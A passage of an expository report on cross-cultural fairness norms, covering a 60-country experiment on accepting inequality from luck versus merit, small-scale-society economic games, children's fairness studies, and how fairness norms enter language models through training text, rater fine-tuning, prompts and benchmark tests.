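| South Africa | 50 | 40 | 55 | 13 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 58 | 1 |
| Vietnam | 59 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 | 2 |

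In most countries only about 330 spectators faced each condition, so chance could move an average by up to about 0.05. A difference of a few places in the table could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between Norway and China is far too large for that.

Norwegian spectators usually split a lottery prize, while Chinese spectators usually left it with the winner. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the journal article, reports that a majority in China and India opposed redistributing gains from luck. Bertil Tungodden, one of the economists who ran the study, says in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that the libertarian view was most common in those two countries. He calls Norway meritocratic rather than egalitarian, because Norwegians became much more willing to accept inequality once one worker had outperformed the other.

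A country's position in one column poorly predicts its position in the next. Americans ranked near the middle in how much inequality they accepted after a lottery, but they accepted more after a performance contest than people in almost any other country. Bangladesh and China are among the three countries where performance made the least difference. Chinese spectators left a lot of inequality in both conditions, while Bangladeshi spectators left less after a performance contest than those in any other country. If the shares are right, both countries have few meritocrats, but China has many more libertarians and Bangladesh many more egalitarians.

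Almås and colleagues also compare members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, with the rest. Spectators outside the OECD accepted more inequality than those inside it after a lottery but less after a performance contest. The correlation between a country's share of meritocrats and the logarithm of its national income per person is 0.62. In these data, the view that performance justifies higher pay and luck does not is found mainly in rich Western countries, although much of the debate about meritocracy assumes that people everywhere hold it. Egypt and Jordan, however, are also among the ten countries where performance made the most difference.

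### The cost of sharing

Economists have traditionally justified inequality by the cost of removing it. In the pooled data from the 2020 presentation, replacing luck with performance raised average inequality by 0.259, while making redistribution costly raised it by only 0.050. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper article about the 2025 working paper, gives averages of 0.366 for luck, 0.678 for performance and 0.417 for costly redistribution, which imply a higher effect of performance, 0.31, and the same effect of cost, 0.05. In both sources, the reason for the inequality mattered at least five times as much as the cost of reducing it. Only about a third of the countries showed a clear effect of cost.

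Almås and colleagues interpret this with a simple model. The spectator chooses y, the amount that the worker without earnings will receive, to maximise

V = −β(y − m)² − (cy)²

Here m is the amount the spectator thinks fair for that worker, β is the weight on fairness relative to efficiency, and c is the cost of redistribution, which is 0 in the free condition and 1 in the costly one. When redistribution is free, the second term is zero and the best choice is y = m for any value of β. When it is costly, the best choice is y = mβ/(β + 1).

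Suppose a spectator in the costly condition thinks two dollars would be fair. With β = 1, the best amount is one dollar and the closest option is 3.60/1.20, so the spectator's inequality score rises from 0 to 0.5. With β = 9, the best amount is 1.80 dollars and the closest option is still 2/2, so the score doesn't change. If most people had been like the spectator with β = 1, the average would have risen by much more than 0.05. But the result doesn't mean that people ignore waste altogether, because the three options are too far apart to show whether people would make small concessions to efficiency. The experiment also covers only one kind of cost, and has no counterpart to a high earner who works less because of higher taxes.

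### Fairness views and what governments do

Spectators in the experiment know where an inequality came from, but in real life people have to guess. Two meritocrats can therefore disagree about taxes. One who thinks the rich worked harder than everyone else will want little redistribution, and one who thinks they were lucky will want a lot. Gallup therefore also asked respondents which factors, such as luck, hard work, selfishness and illegal activities, they thought had made the rich richer in their own country. Worldwide, people believe luck plays a greater role than merit.

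In the 2020 analysis, people who left less inequality between the two workers also wanted their government to redistribute more. So did people who attributed inequality to luck, family background, crime or selfishness, while those who attributed it to hard work wanted less. Fairness views and beliefs about the causes of inequality were uncorrelated. An AI system that advises on tax policy would need to distinguish between the two. A user who objects to a tax may hold a different fairness norm from the system's, or may share its norm but disagree about the facts, and evidence is relevant only to the second disagreement.

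The pattern also holds between countries, with people in more unequal societies leaving more inequality in the experiment. Almås and colleagues found the same when they compared regions. In the 2025 working paper, fairness views and beliefs about the source of inequality help explain how much governments redistribute, while concern for efficiency matters less. But the fit is far from perfect. In most of the 60 countries, people considered the existing inequality unfair and largely supported reducing it. The United States was the most striking exception.

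These findings don't establish which way causation runs. People who grow up with a generous welfare state may come to see gains from luck as something to share, or people who already think so may vote for a welfare state. Almås and colleagues describe both possibilities and leave the question open. Some evidence suggests that experience can change a person's view. In an American trial they review, researchers randomly assigned three- and four-year-olds to a full-time preschool, a parenting programme or a control group. More than two years after the intervention ended, the children who had attended preschool were more egalitarian than the control group. This effect of schooling on children in one country does not show how much of the gap between Norway and China comes from institutions.

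### Americans and Norwegians

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden had already used the same three conditions, also with spectators from the general population, in a study of the United States and Norway published in 2020. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in every condition. When performance rather than luck decided who got the money, inequality rose by about 20 points on a 100-point scale in the United States and about 15 in Norway. The cost of redistribution had no significant effect on the Americans and only a weakly significant one on the Norwegians.

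The share of meritocrats was similar in the two countries, and below half in both. The United States had many more libertarians and Norway many more egalitarians. Libertarians and meritocrats both let the more productive worker keep the money, so the performance condition alone would make Americans look especially committed to merit. The lottery shows that many of them would also let a worker keep money won by luck.

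In the earlier study, performance had a larger effect in the United States than in Norway, but the 60-country study found the reverse. One possible reason is that spectators in the earlier study could redistribute any amount, while those in the later study had only three options. Whether Norwegians are more meritocratic than Americans seems to depend on details of the task. In both studies, however, Norwegians accepted less inequality than Americans, and the source of the inequality mattered greatly in both countries.

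Highly educated Americans accepted significantly more inequality than less educated ones, as Barr and Miller (2019) point out in *The effect of education, income inequality and merit on inequality acceptance*, a comment on the study. In Norway, highly educated people accepted less inequality than less educated people, but the difference was not significant. A survey that reached mainly graduates would therefore have exaggerated the gap between the two countries.

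### Inequality between children in Shanghai and Norway

In *Acceptance of Inequality Between Children*, Cappelen, Falch and colleagues examined how early the difference between Norway and China appears. They had adults in Shanghai and Norway divide real rewards between pairs of children, the youngest of whom were five. The 2022 working paper reports that adults in Shanghai left twice as much inequality between the children as adults in Norway did, and that this held when the researchers varied the children's ages. The adults accepted more inequality between older children than between younger ones, and less between children than between adults.

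Some of the difference may come from what adults think children should learn. *Fair or Unfair?*, a summary by the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes a follow-up question about whether it is important for children to learn that life is not always fair. Adults in both places broadly agreed, but agreement was stronger in Shanghai, and people who agreed more strongly allowed more inequality.

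Adults made the decisions in this study, but in the Science Norway interview Tungodden describes the result as acceptance of luck "in Chinese five-year-olds" and says that people's views start on day one. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that adults in Shanghai apply a tolerant norm even to very young children. Children may well learn the norm this way, but the study did not measure whether they had. Where researchers have asked children to decide, their views changed with age. In a Norwegian study that Almås and colleagues review, most fifth-graders were egalitarian, while most children from seventh grade onwards were meritocrats.

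### What counts as luck, and what counts as a choice

Spectators in all 60 countries heard that a lottery had decided the earnings, but they may have understood this differently. Tungodden notes that in some cultures there is no such thing as luck, because everything has a meaning. A spectator who believes that fate or divine will decided the lottery may think the winner was meant to have the money. That spectator would count as a libertarian in the experiment, although their reason has little to do with accepting arbitrary inequality. Tungodden and his colleagues plan to study the role of religion.

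Even Americans accept some kinds of luck more readily than others. Yusof and Sartor had workers earn different amounts because the experimenters matched them at random with buyers who needed particular skills. Workers couldn't control the match, and it had nothing to do with their effort. American participants still accepted the resulting inequality more readily than inequality from pure chance, and results in France and China pointed in the same direction. The translator who earned four times as much because work in their language happened to pay more was lucky in this sense, so a spectator who would share out a lottery prize might still let that translator keep the 600 dollars.

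Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) suggest a different explanation for the Chinese results. In both the luck and performance conditions, a spectator who does nothing leaves the money at 6/0, so someone reluctant to interfere in other people's pay makes the same choices as a libertarian. To separate the two, they gave students at elite universities in China and France pairs of workers whose starting splits ranged from very unequal to fairly equal. The Chinese students were more likely than the French to leave both the very unequal and the fairly equal splits unchanged. A preference for inequality would not explain why they did so with the fairly equal splits.

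Their participants were elite students, whereas the 60-country study used representative samples, so reluctance to choose may explain less of the result for China as a whole. It probably isn't the full explanation either, because adults in Shanghai did respond to the source of inequality between children, though less than Norwegians did. Still, which explanation is right matters for the agent that pays the translators. If Chinese users believe that a lucky gain belongs to whoever received it, the agent should leave such gains alone. If they only dislike overriding an existing allocation, we can learn little from their answers about how the agent should divide money that nobody has allocated yet.

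### Disagreement inside each country

A national average near the middle can result from people making opposite choices, as with students' contributions to a common pot. The 2025 working paper found substantial support for both the libertarian and the egalitarian view in many countries. An agent that always paid 4.50/1.50 as a compromise in those countries would satisfy neither side.

People's basic characteristics are also poor predictors of which side they are on. In the pooled analysis of the 60 countries, women left 0.013 less inequality than men, and people in towns and cities left 0.011 less than people elsewhere. Income and education made differences of less than 0.01. All of these are far smaller than the 0.259 difference between performance and luck. An agent that knew a user's country, sex, income and education would still have to ask whether the user accepts inequality that comes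 from luck.

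## Why the results differ and what they can be trusted to show

Machiguenga proposers offered about a quarter of the money, and graduate students in Los Angeles offered about half. One explanation for such gaps is that people learn different norms for dealing with strangers depending on the markets, religions and other institutions around them. Another is that people everywhere share an evolved psychology that responds to local conditions such as hunger, disease or war. The two groups may also have understood the game differently and so were not answering the same question.

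These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different consequences for someone building an AI system. A learned norm may last for generations, while a response to hunger may disappear after a good harvest. A difference in how people interpret a laboratory game may not correspond to any difference in behavior outside the laboratory.

In *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, Hruschka and Henrich (2013) review why some populations favour family, friends and neighbours over strangers more strongly than others do. They point out that the possible mechanisms work at different speeds. People respond to signs of danger almost immediately, learn norms over years, and adapt genetically over many generations. In experiments, thinking about death, disease or uncertainty makes people favour their own group more. War can have a lasting effect.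 In Georgia and Sierra Leone, Bauer and colleagues found that people who had lived through war between the ages of about 7 and 20 were more egalitarian towards their own group, but no different towards outsiders.

### Markets, religion and community size

The main evidence for learned norms comes from a second round of the fifteen-society project. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues (2010) had 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new, play the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games for a day's wage. The experimenters taught each player individually and tested whether they understood the rules. Responders and onlookers had to state in advance which offers they would punish, from 0% upwards in steps of 10%. In the first round, some groups had made too few low offers to show how their responders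 would treat them, and this method avoided that problem.

The researchers measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it buys, and averaged this over each community. It was 0% among the Hadza, 7% among the Tsimane and 100% in Missouri and in Accra, the capital of Ghana. They also recorded whether each player practised a world religion, by which they meant Islam or Christianity. They then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts each player's offer from several factors at once:

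offer = constant + a × (market integration) + b × (world religion) + controls

The world religion variable is 1 for people who follow a world religion and 0 for everyone else. The controls are age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. The table converts *a* into the difference associated with 20 more percentage points of market integration.

| Game | 20 points more market integration | World religion | Range of population averages |
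|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | +3.4 points | +6.4 points (p = 0.08) | 26% to 47% |
| Ultimatum | +2.0 points | +10.4 points | 25% to 51% |
| Third-party punishment | +2.2 points | +0.5 points (p = 0.88) | 20% to 43% |

These estimates suggest that a player who followed a world religion in a fully market-based community would give 23 points more in the dictator game than a player with neither markets nor a world religion. The difference would be 20 points in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third-party game. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the link between markets and giving, because the link also appears in the dictator game, where players can't be punished. In the other two games, the estimated link stayed the same when the researchers accounted for how readily each population punished.

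Punishment depended on community size instead. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues scored each responder and onlooker by the lowest offer, up to half, that the person would leave unpunished. Someone who punishes offers of 0% and 10% but nothing higher scores 20. In their model, the most common score is 0, meaning no punishment, in a community of 50 people and 50 in a community of 5,000. The researchers had predicted this. In a camp of 50, everyone hears about a cheat and can refuse to help him later, so nobody has to give anything up to punish him. Gossip works less well as a community grows, so people need another way to enforce the norm.

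These results count against one evolutionary account, in which humans have instincts suited to small groups of relatives and long-term partners and mistakenly apply them to strangers. That account does not easily explain why people in the smallest communities, with the least market contact, give strangers the least and rarely punish unfairness. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that a shared psychology responds to local conditions, because market towns and foraging camps differ in their conditions as well as their norms.

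### What fifteen populations can establish

Even the largest version of the regression for dictator offers, with 416 offers, contains only 30 values for market integration, from 15 populations, because everyone in a community has the same value. Testing another hundred people in the same village would improve the estimate of that village's average offer but add almost no information about how offers vary with market integration.

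With so few populations, a single one can change the result considerably. Market integration accounts for 52% of the variation in the populations' average dictator gifts, but 71% without the Au, who give a lot although they buy almost none of their food. With the Au included, the correlation is 0.72, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.0, so the true share of variation could be as low as 16%.

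As in the first round, a population's average is a poor predictor of how its individual members behave. Market integration, religion and all the controls together account for only about 10% of the variation in individual dictator gifts.

The result for religion is weaker than the one for markets. About 89% of the players followed a world religion, and those who didn't were concentrated in a few populations, especially the Hadza, none of whom followed one. Once the researchers allowed for differences between continents, the link between religion and offers disappeared, while the links with markets and community size remained. Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues call any conclusion about religion "quite tentative". The researchers left Accra out of the finding on community size because they had recruited there through small firms rather than villages. Three other populations did not play the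 third-party game, so the community-size result for onlookers comes from eleven populations.

Nobody assigned communities to markets at random, so something else could produce both market integration and larger offers. The regression adjusts for factors such as income and schooling, but not for how well the local courts work. Causation could also run the other way, since fair-minded people might move to places with more trade. Hruschka and Henrich cite a study by Rustagi and colleagues of 57 Ethiopian communities whose members have customary rights that tie them to their land. More market integration still went with more prosocial behaviour there, so migration is probably not the explanation. But trade may also grow faster where people already deal fairly with strangers. Hruschka and Henrich include this effect in their version of the market hypothesis, in which fairness norms help markets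 spread and people learn those norms by taking part in markets.

The 2010 study is good evidence that treatment of strangers varies with market integration, at least across these populations, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a particular village's norms if a road and a shop were built there next year.

### When children begin to differ

Studying children is another way to compare the explanations. If people learn local norms, young children in different societies should behave alike at first, and their behavior should diverge as they learn.

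*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2020) found roughly this pattern in eight societies. Each child chose between a generous option, which gave one reward to the child and one to a stranger, and a selfish option, which gave the child both (University of York, 2019). The choices of children in different societies did not diverge until about ages 8 to 10, according to ASU News' *Choose the generous reward* (2019).

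To measure what people thought was right, the researchers also showed participants two videos, one in which the generous option was described as "right and good to choose" and one in which the selfish option was, and asked which was more correct. Adults were more likely to choose generously in communities where most people preferred the generous video, which connects a descriptive norm with an injunctive one. House and colleagues conclude that children everywhere develop a similar psychology for responding to norms, and that societies differ because their norms differ. On this view, the first two explanations are both partly right.

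Age alone can't separate the influence of norms from that of local hunger or safety, because a nine-year-old has had more experience of both than a five-year-old. The agreement between adults' choices and their neighbours' moral judgments is better evidence for norms. The age at which the differences appear fits poorly with Tungodden's suggestion that Chinese and Norwegian views of luck diverge from day one, although sharing with a stranger and accepting someone else's lottery win are different tasks.

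Punishment may follow a different course. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment (2020)* covers 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. The children began to punish selfishness towards others in middle childhood, and punishment developed similarly across the societies.

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, studied what children refuse instead of what they give. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter offered each pair a division of sweets or other small treats, and one child, the actor, could accept or reject it. If the actor rejected it, neither child got anything. Some divisions were equal, with one treat each. In one condition, the unequal divisions gave the actor one treat and the other child four,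 and in the other condition the amounts were reversed.

In all seven countries, children came to reject getting less than the other child, American and Canadian children by the age of 4 to 6 and Mexican children by 10. Children in only three of the countries, the United States, Canada and Uganda, also came to reject getting more, and they did so several years later.

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can explain why a child rejects one treat when the other child would get four, but not why a child rejects four when the other would get one. In the first case, the child's utility from accepting is 1 − 3α, so the child rejects if α is above 1/3, which is an ordinary value. In the second, it is 4 − 3β, so the child rejects only if β is above 4/3, but the model requires β to be less than 1. If each treat is worth as much to the child as the last, a child who rejects the four treats must therefore have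 some motive other than a dislike of inequality. Blake and colleagues suggest that the child may be following a rule or may care about what the other child will think.

Blake and colleagues caution that these refusals may not all reflect fairness. A child who refuses one treat so that a rival won't get four may be acting from spite or a concern for status. In Uganda, the schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have encouraged Western norms, but the children may also have had local reasons for refusing. Each condition had only about 60 actors per country on average, spread over a wide range of ages. Children who accept an advantage at 12 may also reject it at 20, so in the four countries where the study did not find children refusing an advantage, they may begin to do so later.

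### Different results from the same people

Most comparisons between societies use one or a few communities to represent each. If villages of a single people differ as much as whole societies do, an apparent difference between two societies may only be a difference between two villages. Lamba and Mace made this objection in 2011, after running a public goods game in 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people of central India. The villages differed about as much as separate societies had in earlier studies. Lamba and Mace attributed this variation partly to demography and ecology rather than culture.

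Results for the same population can differ widely between studies, as they did for the Tsimane. In Gurven's original experiment, they gave 32% in the dictator game, and every player gave something. *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* (Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) repeated the game about 15 years later with 109 Tsimane in four villages. They gave 5.9% on average, and the typical player gave nothing. In the 2010 study, which also included Tsimane players, every population averaged at least 26%.

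Sorokowski and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Gurven's players took part in several games in a row, some of which involved give and take, and they had 20 bolivianos to divide, compared with 10 in the later study. By then the Tsimane had also become more involved in the local economy, and Gurven had suggested that families who can buy what they need may share less. If that is what happened, market integration reduced giving, the opposite of the pattern across the 15 populations. The later study can't show which reason is correct. But an agent built on "the Tsimane norm" from one experiment would be very different from an agent built on the norm from the other.

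A reasonable reply to the argument about villages is that Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues expect neighbouring villages to differ, because they define norms as local equilibria and measure market integration by community. Variation between villages is evidence against a single norm for a whole people, but each village could still have its own. This reply doesn't explain the Tsimane results, though. Both studies used anonymous, one-shot games, yet their results differ by 26 points, more than the whole range of average dictator gifts in the 2010 study.

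### Giving in the game and sharing at home

People who share a great deal in daily life sometimes give relatively little in a dictator game. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner found this among the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa, who have a recent history of hunting and gathering. She describes the game as "a social and cultural vacuum". Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020) cite her work and report something similar in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*.

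The Ik had a worse reputation than the Ju/'hoansi. In *The Mountain People* (1972), the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described them as a loveless people with a culture of selfishness, and many scholars believed him. Turnbull had lived among them during a severe famine. Townsend, who did fieldwork there from 2016, saw households share food, water, beer and money almost every day. Ik people say *tomora maráŋ*, "it's good to share", and consider it normal to share more in the dry months, which they call the hunger season. Townsend and colleagues conclude that famine had left people physically unable to cooperate. The Ik's behaviour in 1966 was therefore a poor guide to their norms.

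To see whether these customs affect play, Townsend and colleagues randomly assigned 120 Ik adults to four versions of the dictator game. In the plain version, players divided a day's wage with an anonymous member of their community and gave 23% on average. A second described the recipient as someone in need, perhaps old and hungry. A third began with questions about the *kíʝáwika*, earth spirits that many Ik believe bring trouble to people who don't share. Neither change clearly raised giving by itself, but players in the fourth version, which combined them, gave significantly more than those in the plain version.

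So the 23% is not a fixed measure of how generous the Ik are. But with only 30 players in each version, the experiment can't show that need and the spirits work only in combination. Mentioning need also changes the question, because people may sincerely think that a hungry old person should get more than an unknown neighbour. Players may also have guessed from the questions about spirits what the researchers hoped to see. Townsend and colleagues compare the 23% with 17 earlier studies and find it within the range they would expect for a new study. But that range runs from about 19% to 52%, so most societies would fall within it.

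The available evidence doesn't show that differences between societies are only differences in framing cues. Jiao and Zhao (2023), in *Individualism, Collectivism, and Allocation Behavior*, had Chinese students circle words such as "I" and "my" or "we" and "ours" in a story and imagine a matching scene before playing dictator and ultimatum games. Students given the "I" story gave slightly less as dictators, but ultimatum offers did not differ. The dictator result was only borderline, and the comparison treated each student's ten decisions as if ten different people had made them, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. An effect this small doesn't come close to explaining why one population offers twice as much as another.

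The use of cash may also reduce giving. Townsend and colleagues note that people associate cash with transactions, and food and housing with sharing. But when Sorokowski and colleagues tested this with packs of cookies and fish hooks as well as coins, the Tsimane gave almost nothing of any of them, so the type of good doesn't explain the low giving in that experiment. Anonymity might explain it, since the Ik normally share with people they know, in full view of others.

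### What the games measure

Baumard and Sperber object that players in different places may interpret the same game differently. In *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, Jiménez-Buedo (2026) develops a similar objection into a general argument against using the games as measuring instruments.

Jiménez-Buedo criticizes the philosopher Francesco Guala's comparison of the ultimatum game to a thermometer that researchers can take from place to place to measure people's sensitivity to social norms. If the comparison were right, the low Machiguenga offers would mean that the Machiguenga are less sensitive to norms than people in Los Angeles, which she considers absurd. The Machiguenga presumably care about their own norms as much as anyone does, and those norms gave the game a different meaning, in which a low offer was just bad luck. She thinks it is fair to say that the two groups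 played different games under the same rules.

She accepts that measurement often begins with a rough instrument and a vague idea of what it measures. Early thermometers were unreliable and the concept of temperature was vague, and scientists improved the two together. But she sees little sign of this happening with the games. Researchers use the dictator game to study altruism, fairness, norm-following and ethnic discrimination, usually without defining what a gift of 30% measures.

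The effects of small rule changes add to the doubt. Dictators give less when they can hide their choice, and when they can take money from the other player as well as give it, they often take it. Some economists concluded that ordinary dictator gifts reflect social pressure or a wish to please the experimenter. But Krupka and Weber paid people to judge how appropriate each choice was, and found that the judgments changed with the rules in a way that explained both the giving and the taking. Dictators seem to follow a norm in both versions of the game, but one specific to the situation.

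The experimenters tested comprehension, and the 2010 team found that differences in it had no measurable effect on behaviour. This is the usual reply to worries about misunderstanding. It addresses confusion about the rules but not Jiménez-Buedo's point, because a player can calculate every payoff correctly and still see the money as a gift from a rich visitor, a lottery prize or a test of character.

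A better answer, from Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, is that they used cash and anonymity on purpose, to remove the information people need to treat someone as kin, a friend or a superior. Players then rely on whatever norm they have for people outside lasting relationships. On this view, how players read the game is part of what the experiment is meant to reveal. Offers also rose with market integration in three different games, which would be surprising if interpretation were just noise.

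Both sides can be right about different claims. The critique is convincing against the idea that fairness can be measured on a scale, with one population scoring 26 and another 48. It is much weaker against the claim that the two populations apply different norms to the same situation, a claim Jiménez-Buedo herself accepts in the Machiguenga case. She adds that the games alone did not reveal those norms, since much of what Henrich learned came from interviews and fieldwork.

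### Norms for strangers

The safest inference for an AI designer is therefore that communities differ in how they think people should divide money with anonymous strangers, and in whether they will pay to punish a stingy division. These differences don't show that the Hadza or the Machiguenga are less fair than Missourians.

Suppose a developer gives an agent a "generosity" setting of 23% for Ik users, based on the plain dictator game. If the agent divides a windfall between a user and an unknown person, the number is relevant, though uncertain. If the agent helps a village manage its grain in the hunger season, the same setting could lead it to advise a family to keep most of its grain while a neighbour goes hungry, at the time of year when the Ik think people should share more. To avoid this, the developer would have to ask Ik people what someone with grain owes a neighbour without any,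 as House and colleagues asked people which choice was right, and check the answers against what families do.

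## How fairness norms enter AI systems and which ones current models show

A developer can give an agent a fairness norm as a number, like the "generosity" setting for Ik users, but most norms enter less explicitly. Current agents mostly run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to answer people. Such a model will divide 900 dollars between two translators in some way even if no one has decided how it should.

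### Formulas, text and ratings

The older route is to write a fairness norm into the system's objective. In 2018, researchers at DeepMind added a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to the rewards of simulated agents that learned by trial and error, and found that it could help groups of agents look after a shared resource. The judgment about fairness in such a system comes from whoever chose α, β and the reference point, and less directly from the experimental subjects whose choices those values were based on. The system doesn't account for anything the formula leaves out, such as the hours each translator worked.

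Training text comes mostly from people who write online, so people who don't, or who can't write freely, have less influence on the judgments it contains. *Whose Values Prevail?* (Qi, Papyshev and colleagues, 2025) compared survey answers from GPT-3.5 Instruct, an OpenAI model, with those of people in 64 countries and territories. The model matched richer countries better, and a rating of internet freedom, which covers access, censorship and users' rights, accounted for part of this link. The share of people online did not clearly account for any of it. Both figures are only indirect measures of what the training text contains, and most of the link remained unexplained.

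Text also records what people say about sharing more often than what they do, and it includes published reports of the games. When an experimenter asks a model for an offer, the model may already have been trained on reports that students usually offer 40% to 50%.

Developers then train the model further (fine-tuning), often on people's ratings of its answers. The raters' judgments shape the model, but only on the questions the developer asks and under the definitions the developer supplies. Raters told to favor "fair" divisions, with no definition of fair, will each apply their own norm. If the developer defines fair as equal, the ratings will reflect the developer's norm, whoever the raters are.

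In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied what happens when raters disagree. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. At least two people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

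The researchers fine-tuned seven models on women's ratings and, separately, on men's. The models trained on women's ratings produced answers that were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic. Training on ratings from liberal instead of conservative raters, or from White instead of Black raters, raised emotional awareness by about five points. So the choice of raters has a small effect on the model. It is hard to say how much the training reduced the raters' original difference, because the 18% difference between raters and the 3.5-point difference between models are in different units. Raters also often disagreed with others in their own group. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

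The method of handling disagreement among raters affected the toxicity score more than twice as much as the raters' sex did. Compared with no fine-tuning, training on every individual rating cut the score by 0.242, while training on the majority vote cut it by 0.158. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

Their other results only partly support this. Averaging the ratings cut toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping them all, even though an average also hides who disagreed. Unlike a majority vote, however, an average shifts when a minority objects strongly. Keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed cut toxicity by just 0.039, but this rule discards most of the data, which alone could explain the poor result. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the outputs, so all of these figures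 depend on how that model rates toxicity.

The same choice would arise with the translators, although nobody in the study divided money. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters want to pay each translator 450 dollars, and 40 want to pay by hours worked, 600 to one and 300 to the other. Training on the majority vote teaches the model to split the money equally. Training on the average teaches it to pay 510 and 390, which no rater asked for. Keeping every rating preserves the minority's 40 ratings in the data, but the agent still has to choose one split, and may choose the more popular one every time.

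### Principles and prompts

A developer can also write down principles in advance and have a model use them to judge answers during training, a method called constitutional AI. Ali and colleagues object that this bypasses human disagreement because a small group settles the principles beforehand, though some developers have asked members of the public for suggestions. Written principles can also leave much open to interpretation. "Treat both parties fairly" is compatible with both a 450/450 split and a 600/300 split, so the model's choice depends on what it learned from text and ratings.

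The last instructions come from the prompt. A business that deploys a model usually writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) found that agents playing the dictator game often strongly favored fair divisions, but that the system prompt significantly changed their behavior. A norm stated in the prompt reflects the judgment of the business or the user, but incidental wording can affect the division even when the prompt states no norm.

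The language of the prompt may also affect which fairness norms a model shows. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, describe an earlier study that gave five models the Moral Machine dilemmas, about whom a self-driving car should spare, in several languages. The same model's preferences differed between languages. Language probably affects how models divide money as well, but choosing whom a car should hit is a very different task.

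### Twelve small models

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve models on several games that earlier researchers had used with people. All twelve are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results don't describe the largest commercial models. A model's average counted as a match if it was reliably within 5 percentage points of the human average for offers and gifts, or 10 points for contributions to a common pot.

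The table shows six of the models. All figures are shares of the money available. The games in the last two columns had no punishment.

| Player | Ultimatum offer | First-round contribution | Tenth-round contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
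| Llama3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Only one of the twelve models, Qwen2.5-14B, matched human offers in the ultimatum game, and none matched the average human gift of 28% in the dictator game. The models' average ultimatum offers ranged from 20% to 60%, wider than the range of 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Even the Qwen models, all made by the Chinese company Alibaba, ranged from 22% to 60%.

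In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data started by contributing about half of their endowment, as people do. Human contributions then usually decline as the average player learns to hold back when others do, but seven of the models ended up contributing more than at the start and only one contributed less.

Bin Tareaf could compare games with and without punishment for nine models, using rules close to those that Herrmann and colleagues used with students in sixteen cities. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the models, by as much as 53% of a player's endowment. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment and did not change in the two that never punished.

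The human benchmark for this game is a single experiment in which punishment raised contributions. Students in Muscat and Athens would also have failed to match this result. But punishment did not significantly lower contributions in any of the sixteen cities, so the four models don't simply resemble a city that the benchmark left out. The amounts the models spent on punishment also don't show whether they punished free riders or generous players, a distinction that mattered greatly among the students.

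### Does a refusal express a norm?

To find out why the models refused offers in the ultimatum game, Bin Tareaf showed each model the same offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, under two sets of rules. Under the usual rules, a responder who refuses gets nothing. Under the altered rules, a responder who refuses gets 40 points, so one who wants the most points should refuse an offer of 37 and accept an offer of 45.

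The only model with a cut-off of 40 was also the only one specially trained in step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even taking 10 points when a refusal would have paid 40. Two models refused nearly everything under the usual rules. Qwen3-32B had no cut-off under the usual rules, but under the altered rules it refused offers up to 30 and accepted 33. That cut-off is close to the threshold of about a third that researchers often report for people, and the model lost points by using it. Bin Tareaf interprets the cut-off as a product of memorized training text. An average rejection rate would not have shown any of these differences.

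Trivial changes to the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the rules. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two possible actions in the prompt for another cooperation game, one model cooperated 58 percentage points less often. Only 8 of 71 such changes in presentation had a significant effect, while changes in content, such as a selfish persona or a moral framing, had one in about half of the tests. People also respond to framing, as the Ik did when Townsend mentioned need and the earth spirits, but the order of two options gives a player no information about the situation.

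### Differences between developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison of larger commercial models, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Its main results concern the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing.

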